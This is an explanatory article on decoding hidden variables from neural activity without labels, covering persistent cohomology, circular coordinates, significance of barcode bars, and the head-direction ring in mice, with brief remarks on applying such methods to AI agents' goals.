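# Decoding hidden agent variables without labels, from grid-cell tori to goal representations

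## What it means to decode a variable without labels

Neural decoding estimates some quantity from the activity of neurons, such as where a rat is in a box, which way its head points, or what it has just seen. This usually requires simultaneous records of the neurons and the quantity. For example, an experimenter films a rat, fits a rule that links its neurons' firing to its position at each moment, and then applies the rule to firing recorded without film. The measured positions are the labels. In label-free decoding, the experimenter uses only the neural activity, and tries to infer from its structure that a variable exists and what value it has at each moment.

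Neuroscientists have, with qualifications, decoded the heading and position of rodents from neural activity without labels. Artificial neural networks pose the same problem. Anyone with access to a network can record every unit in it, which nobody can do with a rat, but training doesn't specify what the units' activations represent. It is an open question whether similar methods could recover an artificial agent's goal, plan or estimate of its surroundings.

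### Activity as a moving point

Suppose an electrode array records N neurons. In any short window, each neuron has a firing rate, the number of spikes it emits per second. The list of all N rates is called an activity vector, and it specifies a point in a space with N axes, one per neuron. Distances and angles work in this space as they do in three dimensions, even with 150 neurons. The point moves as the animal moves, and half an hour of recording produces a cloud of thousands of points. We can represent an artificial network's activity the same way, using its units' activations (the numbers they output) instead of firing rates.

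The cloud usually does not spread out in all N directions, as it would if the neurons fired independently. Tuning curves explain why. A tuning curve gives one neuron's average firing rate as a function of some variable. For neurons that respond to heading, Williams, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space*, use the curve w·exp(κ·cos(θ − θᵢ)), where θ is the current heading, θᵢ is the heading at which neuron i fires most, κ sets how sharp the peak is and w scales its height. If every neuron has such a curve with its own θᵢ, then θ alone determines all N rates, apart from noise. As the animal turns, the rates change smoothly, and after a full turn they return to their starting values, so the activity vector traces a closed loop. The loop is one-dimensional however many neurons are recorded. A variable that takes two numbers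 to specify would give a surface instead.

This works only if different headings produce different activity vectors. A single neuron fires at the same rate 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right of its peak, so its activity moves back and forth along a line segment and never forms a loop. Neurons with other peaks distinguish these two headings.

The activity manifold is the curve or surface on or near which the vectors lie. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) reserve the word "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has curvature or holes that a flat projection misses, and demonstrably constrains what the population does. Finding a flat subspace is not enough, because a linear method such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, will always return one. They also note that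 the manifold may copy the shape of the variable, or the circuit's own dynamics may impose its shape, and that in some networks both happen.

### Cells and agents

Head-direction cells are the simplest case. James Ranck discovered them in rats in the 1980s, and he and Jeffrey Taube characterized them in two 1990 papers, according to *Neural encoding of large-scale three-dimensional space*. Each cell fires most when the head points in the cell's preferred direction, regardless of where the animal is or what it is doing. Firing falls to zero roughly 45 degrees to either side of that direction, according to Williams and colleagues. Different cells prefer different directions, so the set of active cells indicates the heading. The cells occur in several brain regions. They were discovered first in the postsubiculum, a cortical area, and then in the anterior thalamus in 1995, according to *The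 anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation*.

Grid cells and place cells both respond to location. A place cell typically fires in one region of a room, while a grid cell fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* (Kang, Xu and Morozov, 2021) also describes conjunctive cells, which fire at lattice points only when the animal's head faces a certain direction.

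Each animal's grid cells divide into 4 to 10 modules. According to *Hexagons all the way down*, cells in the same module share lattice spacing and orientation and differ only in phase, meaning how far each lattice is shifted. A step of one lattice spacing therefore returns every cell in the module to its earlier firing rate, so one module alone cannot distinguish two places a lattice step apart. Because the module's activity repeats along two directions, its manifold should be a torus, a surface that closes on itself in both directions.

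A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions, sometimes with a memory that carries over between steps. Its activity vector is the list of hidden activations at one step. The designers can read off the reward because they wrote it, but the network learns whatever internal variable it uses to guide its actions.

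Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the natural choice of activity vector is the residual stream at one position after one layer. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Even if the text states a goal, the activations may encode a different outcome.

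### Choosing the variable first

The standard way to read a variable from a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the setup Belinkov describes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a network turns an input x into activations at some layer, and a probe learns to map those activations to an estimate of a property z, using a dataset of pairs (x, z) that someone has annotated. For example, the network might classify reviews as favorable or unfavorable, while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

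A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network, so Hewitt and Liang proposed training it again on random labels and counting only the margin between the two scores. Even a large margin doesn't show that the network uses the property. Belinkov cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task on which the network had trained. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, treats a failed probe as weak evidence that a property is absent, since the failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

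The deeper limitation is that somebody has to think of z first. The slides of a talk on the topological approach, *Shape of neural state space*, quote O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's 1971 report on place cells, which describes exposing rats to clicks, whistles, odors, cotton wool and touch to find anything that made their neurons respond. The report focused on 8 of 76 units, and for 31 the experimenters found either no adequate stimulus or no consistent response. Statistical model selection has made such searches more systematic, but as Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017) state in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, it cannot identify a feature that the analyst left out. In a 2018 analysis of parietal cortex reproduced in the slides, posture, speed and self-motion together left about 40 percent of cells unclassified. The speaker also asks whether anyone would have noticed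 grid cells if the variable had not been location.

Guessing which variable to look for is harder in artificial networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone studying a rat's navigation system has good reason to try location first, but an agent's goal may be the one written in its instructions, a substitute that happened to correlate with reward during training, or something with no ready name. A probe trained on the written goal will probably find it whether or not the agent is pursuing it, because the agent has to represent its instructions in order to read them.

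Label-free methods don't need a list of candidate variables, but the variable they return is unnamed. They also tend to return whichever variable dominates the activity, which may not be the one of concern.

### Where labels get back in

A study can fit its decoder without measured values and still depend on them elsewhere. The four places to check are the choice of units, the choice and preparation of the data, the fitting of the coordinate, and the naming of the result.

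Researchers must choose which cells to analyze before they can study the geometry of the cells' activity. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reported the torus in grid cells that made up 8 to 26 percent of the cells in each recording. The researchers found these grid cells by mapping each cell's firing over the floor of the box, grouping cells whose maps repeated in similar ways, and dropping those with strong tuning to head direction. All of this requires tracking the animal. Such maps are routine for grid cells, but no widely accepted measure of tuning exists for goals. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* used widely accepted measures of visual tuning to pick cells, but acknowledges that no such measures exist for arbitrary tasks and brain regions.

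Data selection can supply just as much information about the variable. Gardner and colleagues kept only the waking moments when the rat moved faster than 2.5 centimeters per second, which again uses the tracking data. Preprocessing can also build in a guess about the variable without measuring it. Rybakken and colleagues first smoothed each neuron's firing over about a second to keep slow features and remove faster ones, such as preferences for a phase of the brain's theta rhythm. With a language model, the equivalent is the choice of prompts. An analyst who feeds it sentences that differ only in the day of the week has already supplied the variable, even if the names of the days never enter the calculation.

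A probe uses labels to fit the coordinate, while a label-free method derives it from the shape of the cloud. Labels can still leak into the label-free method if the analyst tries a dozen settings and keeps the one whose output best matches the tracked heading, which amounts to supervised fitting by hand.

The remaining step is to identify what the variable represents. An angle read from a loop has an arbitrary zero and direction of rotation, and nothing in it distinguishes a heading from, say, the phase of a rhythm. Rybakken and colleagues used the tracked head direction only at this stage, to show that their circular variable was the expected one. Labels do the least harm here, because the variable has already been extracted, and the most harm in choosing which units to analyze. If a method requires knowing in advance which cells encode heading, its success doesn't show that it could have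 discovered heading.

### Two early methods

In *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, Curto and Itskov (2008) made the first serious attempt to decode without labels. They asked what a brain area could learn from place cells if it had no access to the outside world. They noted that scientists usually decode using assumptions about the space of stimuli and independent measurements of past stimuli, and that the brain has no such measurements. From the firing, they used only which cells were active together within windows of 250 milliseconds. Cells that fire together have overlapping place fields, the regions in which each cell is active. Their method draws a dot for each cell, joins two dots when their cells fire together, fills in the triangle when three do, and does the same for larger groups. If the place fields are convex and the groups are identified correctly, a theorem of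 topology guarantees that the resulting shape has the same holes as the floor the animal walked on.

Curto and Itskov tested this on simulated rats in five square boxes with zero to four obstacles, each covered by 70 place fields. A trial counted as correct only if the numbers of holes in five dimensions all matched those of the box. Nearly every trial was correct with little noise, and more than half were correct when a tenth of each cell's spikes were moved to random times. Pooling cells from different boxes always produced spurious higher-dimensional holes, which can indicate that the activity does not come from one flat space. They also built a map by treating each group of co-active cells as a place and measuring distance by how much membership changed from one group to the next. After they aligned the map with the real box, its error was about 3 percent of the box's side with 120 to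 140 cells.

The reconstruction used no position data, but it relied on a fair amount of knowledge about place cells: their fields are stable, roughly circular and similar in size, they together cover the whole floor, and obstacles are wider than a field. The distance measure also came from simulations of fields on a flat surface. Every simulated neuron was a place cell, so there was no need to choose which units to use.

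*Using persistent homology to reveal hidden information in neural data* (Spreemann, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) assumes, more realistically, that the experimenter knows some of the relevant variables and suspects there are others. The method fits a statistical model that predicts each neuron's firing from the known variables, subtracts the prediction, and examines the correlations that remain. The known variables are enough if the remaining correlations look randomly shuffled, but if they still have a shape, it is a clue to the missing variables.

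In the main demonstration, 100 simulated neurons responded to heading and to position in a box with a round obstacle. An imaginary researcher knew only about position. Subtracting the effect of position left a loop, which would suggest a circular variable and prompt the researcher to start tracking the head. Subtracting the effect of heading as well left something that resembled noise. Without the subtraction, the combined shape of the two variables did not appear correctly, because one variable can mask another.

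The simulations favored the method because the same kind of model both generated the firing and did the subtracting. Even so, the loop faded when tuning to heading was weak. A more serious problem appeared when Spreemann and colleagues simulated neurons that were tuned only to position but connected in a ring. The method found a circle even though nothing in the simulated world was circular, which shows that a shape in the activity can come from the wiring. With too little averaging over time, the method found two circles.

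By the four checks, this is a mixed method, because it needs measured values of every known variable and only the search through the remainder is label-free. It can indicate that a hidden variable is circular, but not where on the circle the animal was at a given moment. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn, two of whom had worked on the 2015 paper, estimated that position from mouse recordings by treating each moment's activity vector as a point in a cloud and assigning it an angle.

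## How holes in a cloud of points are counted and turned into angles

Most methods for simplifying high-dimensional data describe each point with a few ordinary numbers, which doesn't work well for a ring. Although a ring is one-dimensional, a single number that changes smoothly along it has to return to its starting value after a full circuit, so different headings end up with the same number. Cutting the ring and numbering it from 0 to 360 avoids this, but puts two neighboring headings at opposite ends of the scale. In *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson (2009) proposed using angles as coordinates instead.

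Principal component analysis (PCA) has this problem because it projects the cloud onto straight axes. On a flat ring, the first component is a cosine, which is the same at 60 and 300 degrees. Plotting the first two components shows the ring, and someone who recognizes it can measure the angle around its center, but only if the ring is nearly flat. With sharply tuned head-direction cells, the loop bends through many dimensions because the cells that fire at one heading are silent a quarter turn later. *Lifting Cocycles* (Gaukstad, Nordal and Thaule, 2025) gives an example of a circle in 300 dimensions that PCA fails to recover.

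Two popular nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange the points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. They can follow a bent ring, but they return ordinary coordinates, so with a single coordinate they must fold or tear the ring. With two coordinates they may draw a ring, but they don't measure whether the hole in the drawing is real. Gardner and colleagues used UMAP to visualize the grid-cell torus, then persistent cohomology to measure it. Other methods place points directly on a cylinder or a sphere, but the analyst has to choose the shape in advance.

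### Joining nearby points

Persistent cohomology starts from the distances between all pairs of points, where each point is an activity vector rather than a cell, as it was for Curto and Itskov. We choose a scale r and join any two points that are at most r apart. Wherever three points are all joined, we fill in the triangle; wherever four are, we fill in the tetrahedron, and so on in higher dimensions. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex, which Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, define by the rule that a finite set of points is filled in when no two of them are more than r apart.

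The related Čech complex puts a ball around every point and fills in a triangle only when the three balls share a point. It has the same holes as the union of the balls. The Vietoris–Rips complex is easier to compute because it needs only pairwise distances, and most software uses it.

Betti numbers count the holes in a shape. The first is the number of separate pieces, the second is the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and the third is the number of enclosed cavities.

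| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface only) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-torus | 1 | 3 | 3 |

One of the torus's loops runs around the tube and the other around the central hole. Three independent angles produce a 3-torus, which also has one three-dimensional hole. Kang and colleagues found its Betti numbers in simulated conjunctive cells, where the third angle is the heading. A disc has the same Betti numbers as a point, so a variable that ranges over an open area with no obstacles produces no holes.

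The counts depend on the scale r. If r is too small, every point is its own piece, and if it is too large, everything merges into one solid lump. The method is called "persistent" because it computes the holes at every scale and matches them from one scale to the next. Each hole has a birth, the scale at which it appears, and a death, the scale at which the growing complex fills it. A barcode draws a bar from birth to death for each hole, and a persistence diagram plots the same information as points, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Small changes to the data change the bars only slightly, so a little noise won't remove a long bar.

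### Twelve points on a circle

If 12 points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbors are 30 degrees apart, and the distance between two points k steps apart is 2 sin(15° × k). Only six distances occur, so the complex changes six times.

| Scale r | Newly joined points | Holes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.52 | None | 12 separate pieces |
| 0.52 | Neighbors | 1 loop |
| 1.00 | Two steps apart | The same loop |
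| 1.41 | Three steps apart | The same loop |
| 1.73 | Four steps apart | No loop, 3 cavities |
| 1.93 | Five steps apart | One 5-dimensional hole |
| 2.00 | Opposite points | None |

The loop is born at scale 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52, when all 12 gaps close at once. At the next two scales, the new triangles are slivers along the rim that don't cover the center. At √3 ≈ 1.73, points four steps apart are joined, and four large equilateral triangles appear. Any one of them fills the loop, and each of the other three then encloses a cavity because it spans the same circle. The loop's bar runs from 0.52 to 1.73, so its death scale is 3.35 times its birth scale.

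A circle has no cavities, so the later entries in the table are artifacts of the construction. They agree with a theorem that Adamaszek and Adams use to determine the complex for any regular polygon. The false cavities last only from 1.73 to 1.93, but more data does not always remove such holes. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) proves that samples from the outline of a regular polygon, however dense, can produce almost any number of false even-dimensional holes.

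Adding points raises the ratio of the true bar's death scale to its birth scale. With 120 equally spaced points, the loop is born at 0.05 and still dies at 1.73, a ratio of 33. Uneven spacing lowers the ratio because the loop cannot appear until the largest gap closes. An animal that rarely faces north, for example, leaves such a gap in the recording. *Homotopy distributions for Vietoris-Rips complexes of random circle samples* (Park, 2026) derives exact probabilities for points placed at random. By its formulas, 12 random points form a single loop about 4 percent of the time at scale 1 and about 77 percent of the time at scale 1.62, while 12 equally spaced points always form one at both scales.

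### From a loop to an angle

The barcode shows that a loop exists but not where each point lies on it. Finding those positions relies on a theorem of topology that holds for a shape X, H¹(X;ℤ) ≅ [X,S¹]. The left side is the first cohomology of X with whole-number coefficients, which a computer can calculate from the edges and triangles. The right side is the set of continuous ways to assign an angle to every point of X, counting two as the same if one can be gradually deformed into the other. Every assignment on a disc can be deformed until it is constant, while assignments on a ring differ in how many full turns the angle makes during one trip around.

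To calculate H¹, attach a number α(ab) to each edge, and read it as the amount the angle turns between a and b, in full turns. These numbers have to be consistent. Going from a to c by way of b must turn the angle as much as going directly, so every filled triangle must satisfy

α(ab) + α(bc) − α(ac) = 0.

A set of edge numbers that passes this test is called a cocycle. A cocycle is trivial if we can assign a number f to each point so that every edge from a to b has the value f(b) − f(a). The turns then cancel along every closed path. H¹ treats two cocycles as equal when they differ by a trivial one, so it keeps only the total turning around each hole.

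At any scale between 0.52 and 1, the 12 points have 12 edges and no triangles. Assigning 1 to the edge from point 12 back to point 1, and 0 to the other 11, gives a valid cocycle with one full turn around the loop. But it makes a poor coordinate, because it gives all 12 points the same angle and puts the whole turn on one edge.

The next step smooths the edge numbers by adding a difference f(b) − f(a) to the number on each edge from a to b, with f chosen to make the sum of the squares of the new edge numbers as small as possible. The differences cancel around the loop, so the total stays at 1. Twelve numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so each edge gets 1/12 of a turn, or 30 degrees. Setting point 1 to zero and adding up the turns along the edges gives the points angles of 0, 30, 60 and so on up to 330 degrees, which is correct up to the choice of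 starting point and direction.

Two paths to the same point may give totals that differ by a whole number of turns, which leaves the angle unchanged. The cocycle has to start out with whole numbers to ensure that the difference is always whole. But calculations with whole numbers do not always split into bars, so de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson compute modulo a prime such as 47, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They then convert the results back to whole numbers, a step called lifting, by replacing each number with the equivalent one closest to zero, so that 46 becomes −1.

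Lifting can fail because a triangle's sum may no longer be zero afterward. Gaukstad and colleagues give an example modulo 7, in which a triangle's three numbers satisfy 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Lifting turns the 4 into −3, so the sum becomes 3 − (−3) + 1 = 7. If we first double all three numbers, they lift to −1, 1 and 2, and the sum is −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. They prove that lifting always works when no lifted number is larger in absolute value than (p − 1)/3, where p is the prime.

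However, rescaling can leave a coordinate that wraps around more than once. In one of their examples, it wrapped 23 times before they reduced it to one. A coordinate that wrapped three times around a ring of headings would give the same angle to headings 120 degrees apart. Comparing it with a tracked heading would make the error obvious, but it would be easy to miss without labels. They provide an algorithm that detects the extra turns and divides them out.

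Smoothing also makes the angle depend on how evenly the points cover the ring. Suppose we add a thirteenth point halfway between two neighbors and set the scale to 0.6. That gap now contains three edges instead of one, so any turning there adds more to the sum of squares. The least-squares solution gives the crowded gap 20.6 degrees and each of the others 30.9, although all 12 gaps span 30 degrees. The points remain in the right order, but the angle changes too little across the crowded gap and slightly too much across the others. Least squares is only one way to choose among equivalent cocycles, and *Density-Robust Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2026) notes that a different choice gives different coordinates.

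de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson tested the full procedure on data with known answers. They scattered 400 points around a circle with noise of up to 0.4 in each direction, and the angle from the long bar closely matched the true one. An angle from a short bar did not, because it wrapped around a small gap in the data. In a test closer to neural recordings, they rendered 657 pictures of a colored cube as it turned about one axis and treated each picture as a point in a space of 120,000 dimensions. The procedure recovered the cube's rotation from the pictures alone.

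### Different shapes with the same barcode

Different shapes can have the same Betti numbers, and a shape's Betti numbers can depend on the prime. The Klein bottle is the standard example. A torus can be made by rolling a rectangle into a tube and gluing the ends together. A Klein bottle is made the same way, but with one end reversed before gluing, which is possible without self-intersection only in four or more dimensions.

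If a loop c around the tube of a Klein bottle slides once along the bottle's length, it comes back pointing the other way. So c is equivalent to −c, and 2c is equivalent to zero. Modulo 2, twice anything is zero anyway, so c still counts as a loop and the Klein bottle has Betti numbers (1,2,1), the same as a torus. Modulo an odd prime, we can divide by 2, so c itself is equivalent to zero. The reversed seam also stops the surface from enclosing a cavity, and the Betti numbers become (1,1,0), the same as a circle. Someone who uses only one prime could therefore mistake a Klein bottle for a torus or a circle. Calculating with both 2 and an odd prime distinguishes all three, because the Betti numbers of a torus and a circle don't depend on the prime.

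Changing the prime doesn't always distinguish a torus from other shapes. Two circles and a hollow sphere, all joined at one point, have the same Betti numbers as a torus, (1,2,1), with any prime. We can tell the two shapes apart by plotting one circular coordinate against the other. On a torus the two angles vary independently, so the points fill the whole square. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson obtained a nearly even spread from 400 points on a torus. On two joined circles, one angle stays fixed while the other changes, so the plot shows two lines. A claim to have found a torus is therefore stronger when it includes this plot as well as the barcode.

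### Deciding which bars count

Real barcodes contain many short bars, so the analyst has to decide which bars are noise. The simplest rule, which Kang and colleagues used, is to sort the bars by lifetime, find the largest gap between consecutive lifetimes, and keep every bar above it. If the lifetimes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, the largest gap is between 0.8 and 0.2, so the rule counts two holes. But the rule always keeps at least one bar, so it counts one hole even in pure noise with lifetimes of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.14.

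A second approach is to compare the bars with those from scrambled data. Gardner and colleagues randomly rotated the spike times in their recordings 1,000 times, which breaks the coordination between cells, and accepted bars longer than any from the scrambled data. This rules out uncoordinated firing as the cause of the hole, but not other kinds of coordination, such as many cells becoming more active together when the animal is alert. The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) warns that comparisons with generic random points are often too weak, and that a good comparison has to preserve the features of the data that are not being tested.

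Statisticians have also tried to derive a threshold from theory. One method estimates, with 95 percent confidence for example, how far the observed diagram could be from the true one, and dismisses any bar that an error of that size could have produced. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022) object in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* that this method sets one coarse threshold for the whole diagram and requires restrictive assumptions about the underlying shape.

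They propose a test for individual bars. Instead of a bar's lifetime it uses the ratio of death to birth, so that a hole counts the same whether the cloud is large or small. For the Vietoris–Rips complex, each ratio π is converted into

ℓ = log log π + B,

where B shifts the values so that their average is −0.577. In their experiments the ℓ values of noise bars followed the same curve, a left-skewed Gumbel distribution, almost regardless of how they generated the points. The curve gives the probability that a noise bar would score at least ℓ, which is exp(−e^ℓ).

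Suppose log log π averages −2 over all the bars in a recording, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.14. A noise bar would then have a probability of about 0.007 of reaching 3.35, the ratio of the bar from the 12-point circle. That ratio would be weak evidence of a real hole among 100 noise bars, since we would expect 0.7 of them to reach it by chance. The probability of reaching 33, the ratio of the bar from 120 points, would be about 5 in 10 million.

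The universal curve is a conjecture supported by experiments, including some on data whose points are not independent, such as random walks and audio recordings. This matters because consecutive moments of neural activity are not independent either. Bobrowski and Škraba (2026), in *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles*, have since proved a related result about the largest ratio that noise produces. For loops, this ratio grows with the number of points n as log n / log log n, which increases by only about half between a thousand points and a million. For a true loop in a two-dimensional shape, the ratio grows roughly as the square root of n, or about 32-fold over the same range, so the two should separate clearly with enough data. But the proof covers independent points and the Čech complex, and the corresponding result for the Vietoris–Rips complex is still a conjecture. Bobrowski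 and Škraba still describe deciding which features are significant as "a fundamental challenge".

Real holes do not always last longer than false ones. In simulations for *From Persistence to Survival* (2026), which mixed points from known shapes with noise points, true cavities usually outlived false ones. True pieces and loops did so only when points from the shapes made up less than roughly 10 to 20 percent of the cloud. Above that, they tended to die before the false ones. A small but real hole can have a short bar, and *TopologyUnderstandingNet (TUN)* (2025) points out that a few outliers can produce a long one. Most analysts look for the number of long bars that a known shape would produce and check it against scrambled data. This is reasonable when theory has already predicted a shape, such as a ring or a torus, but much less so otherwise.

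### Outliers and computing cost

One stray point can shorten a loop's bar in the barcode. A point added at the center of the 12-point circle is at distance 1 from all the others, so at scale 1 it joins all of them, and the resulting triangles fill the loop. The loop now dies at 1 instead of 1.73, and its ratio drops from 3.35 to 1.93. In a neural recording, a moment when the cells fall nearly silent could have this effect if it places the activity vector in the middle of the ring. Outliers can also create holes. A few scattered points far from the main cloud can form a large loop with a long lifetime. Such a loop is also born late, so its ratio stays low, which is one of Bobrowski and Skraba's reasons for using ratios.

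The other practical difficulty is the size of the computation. Finding loops requires triangles, and 5,000 points have about 21 billion possible triangles. Reducing the cloud to 1,000 points leaves 166 million, but finding cavities also requires tetrahedra, and 1,000 points have 41 billion possible tetrahedra. Stopping at a moderate scale avoids building most of these, and analysts almost always reduce the number of points as well. Kang and colleagues cut 5,000 moments of simulated activity to 1,000 by removing the most redundant ones. An experiment in *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) used 50 landmark points, 5 percent of the data, and computed the persistent cohomology in less than a tenth of a second. The remaining points can then receive angles by interpolation from nearby landmarks, as the cube pictures did.

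Analysts usually choose landmarks by starting with one point and repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. This covers the cloud evenly and partly corrects for places where the animal lingered, but it also tends to select outliers because they are far from everything else. Analysts therefore often discard points in sparse regions first, which can open a false gap if the animal seldom visited part of the ring. Choosing how many points to discard and how many to keep requires no labels, but both choices affect the barcode.

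## The head-direction ring

By 2019, three research groups had decoded the heading of mice from the same recordings without giving their methods the measured heading. A laboratory at New York University had recorded from seven mice while they searched a box for food and while they slept, and had put the data online. The electrodes reached the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and, in some mice, the postsubiculum. Both regions contain many head-direction cells, and theorists had predicted in the 1990s that the joint activity of such cells would lie on a ring.

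### From a cloud to a heading

One group developed a method called SPUD, short for spline parameterization for unsupervised decoding. It works out the shape of the cloud of activity vectors first and assigns coordinates afterwards:

1. **Topology.** Persistent homology, which gives the same barcode as persistent cohomology, counts the holes in the cloud.
2. **Dimension.** A thin circle and a wide flat band with a hole in the middle have the same Betti numbers, so the barcode can't distinguish a curve from a surface here. One way to estimate the dimension is to count the neighbors within a distance r of each point. Doubling r roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.
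3. **Fitted curve.** For a ring, SPUD fits a closed chain of straight segments, usually with 12 joints. It moves the joints to minimize the total distance from the points to the curve, multiplied by the curve's length. The multiplication penalizes a curve that winds about to reach stray points.
4. **Parameterization.** Each position on the curve gets a number, which is its distance along the curve from an arbitrary start, rescaled so that a full circuit is 360 degrees.
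5. **Projection.** To decode a moment of activity, SPUD finds the nearest position on the curve and reads off the angle.

SPUD therefore uses the barcode only to decide what kind of curve to fit, whereas the cohomological method derives the angle from the loop itself. In the 13-point example, the crowded gap received too small a share of the angle. SPUD avoids this problem in stretches with many points because it measures distance along the curve.

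The SPUD team kept every thalamic cell in the recordings, whatever its tuning. They estimated firing rates over about 100 milliseconds for decoding and counted spikes in one-second windows for the barcode. Before fitting the curve, they usually reduced the data to three dimensions with Isomap, a nonlinear method designed to preserve distances along the cloud. They could also fit the curve without this step, but that sometimes failed.

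The waking activity formed a single ring in all seven mice, with no sign of a torus. In the most fully illustrated session, the loop's bar ran from a scale of about 16 to about 43, a ratio of 2.7. That is lower than the ratio for 12 evenly spaced points on a circle, but the bar still stood out clearly from the others. The activity was much simpler than the mice's behavior, which varied in at least five ways (two coordinates of position, heading, running speed and turning speed).

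The decoded angle closely matched the measured heading once the team had aligned the starting point and the direction of rotation, without stretching or compressing any part of the scale. The ring is therefore isometric, meaning that equal distances along it correspond to equal turns of the head. A circuit that tracks heading by adding up turns needs this property, because the same turn should move the activity equally far from any starting point. SPUD assumes isometry when it assigns the angles, so the evidence for isometry is the match with the measured heading.

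The decoded angle also explained the cells' spiking better than the measured heading did. The difference was statistically significant in the two mice with 37 and 22 cells, but not in a third with 10. This may be because the mouse's internal sense of direction differs from its true heading, or because the camera measured the heading imprecisely. But the comparison favors the decoded angle, because that angle comes from the same spikes it is used to explain. The team fitted the curve on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. This guards against overfitting the curve but doesn't remove the advantage, because the angle at each test moment still comes from the spikes at that moment.

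### Looking for a second variable

The team then asked whether the cells encode anything besides position on the ring. No recording can detect a signal much weaker than the noise, so they searched for structure down to the noise floor. If the ring is the only shared signal, each cell should follow its tuning to the decoded angle, with noise independent of the other cells' noise. The team simulated such cells, matching each one's variability to that of its real counterpart, and the resulting cloud was about as thick as the real one.

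This test is fairly weak because a second variable would make each cell more variable, and the simulation would copy that extra variability as noise. Correlations between cells are more informative. The firing rates of two cells with similar preferred directions rise and fall together as the mouse turns, but if the cells share only heading, the correlation should disappear among moments with the same heading. In the session the team illustrated, accounting for the decoded angle removed about 94 percent of the covariance between cells and left little visible structure, while accounting for the measured heading removed 75 percent. The team concluded that the nucleus's several thousand neurons encode only one variable while the animal is awake, down to the noise floor and assuming the recorded cells are representative.

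Later recordings limit that conclusion to stable surroundings. Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, used calcium imaging, which infers spikes from fluorescence, to record up to 255 cells at once in the same nucleus. The mice's landmark was a white stripe on a surrounding screen, which the researchers removed for two minutes and then showed again 90 degrees away. With the stripe in place, the activity was close to a ring. When it disappeared or moved, the activity also varied along a second dimension. The researchers call this dimension network gain, and it closely followed the cells' total activity.

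Gain dropped in the dark, and it dropped least when the mouse's internal compass pointed toward the remembered position of the stripe. After the stripe reappeared, the compass realigned faster when gain was lower. Recordings made in unchanging surroundings were unlikely to reveal gain, however low their noise. Ajabi and colleagues also used labels, training a neural network on the measured heading and leaving one internal variable free to capture whatever heading did not explain.

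### Evidence from sleep

A ring in waking activity doesn't show that the circuit itself produces the ring. Heading is circular, so the activity vectors would form a ring even if each cell responded separately to sensory signals about the head's direction. In a continuous attractor network, connections between the neurons confine the activity to the ring. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* that a disturbance along the ring should move the activity to a new heading, where it can stay, while a disturbance off the ring should die away. Testing this requires activity that sensory signals aren't driving.

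In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the activity kept moving around a ring nearly identical to the waking one, although the senses no longer provided a heading. The SPUD team measured the average movement at each location in the activity space. Movements in opposite directions mostly canceled on the ring, while away from it the average movement was larger and pointed mainly back toward the ring. The activity also showed no strong preference for particular headings, so the ring did not appear to consist of a few separate resting points.

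The speed of the drift suggests that the circuit has an input suited to moving its activity from one heading to another. During REM sleep the decoded angle wandered at random. In one mouse its squared change grew by about 1.1 radians² per second, which corresponds to a typical drift of 27 degrees in a fifth of a second. This rate was 20 to 50 times that of a matched attractor model with independent noise in each neuron. Independent noise causes little drift because nearly all of it pushes the activity off the ring, and the network corrects it. The model matched the data when the team added noise that pushed the activity along the ring, as the signal for a head turn would.

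Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, analyzed the same recordings and also found a ring in waking and REM activity. They computed each cell's tuning to positions on the ring from the REM data alone, then used those tuning curves to accurately decode the awake mouse's heading, up to the starting point and direction of rotation. Researchers usually do the reverse and apply a decoder trained on waking data to sleep, when there is no true heading to check it against.

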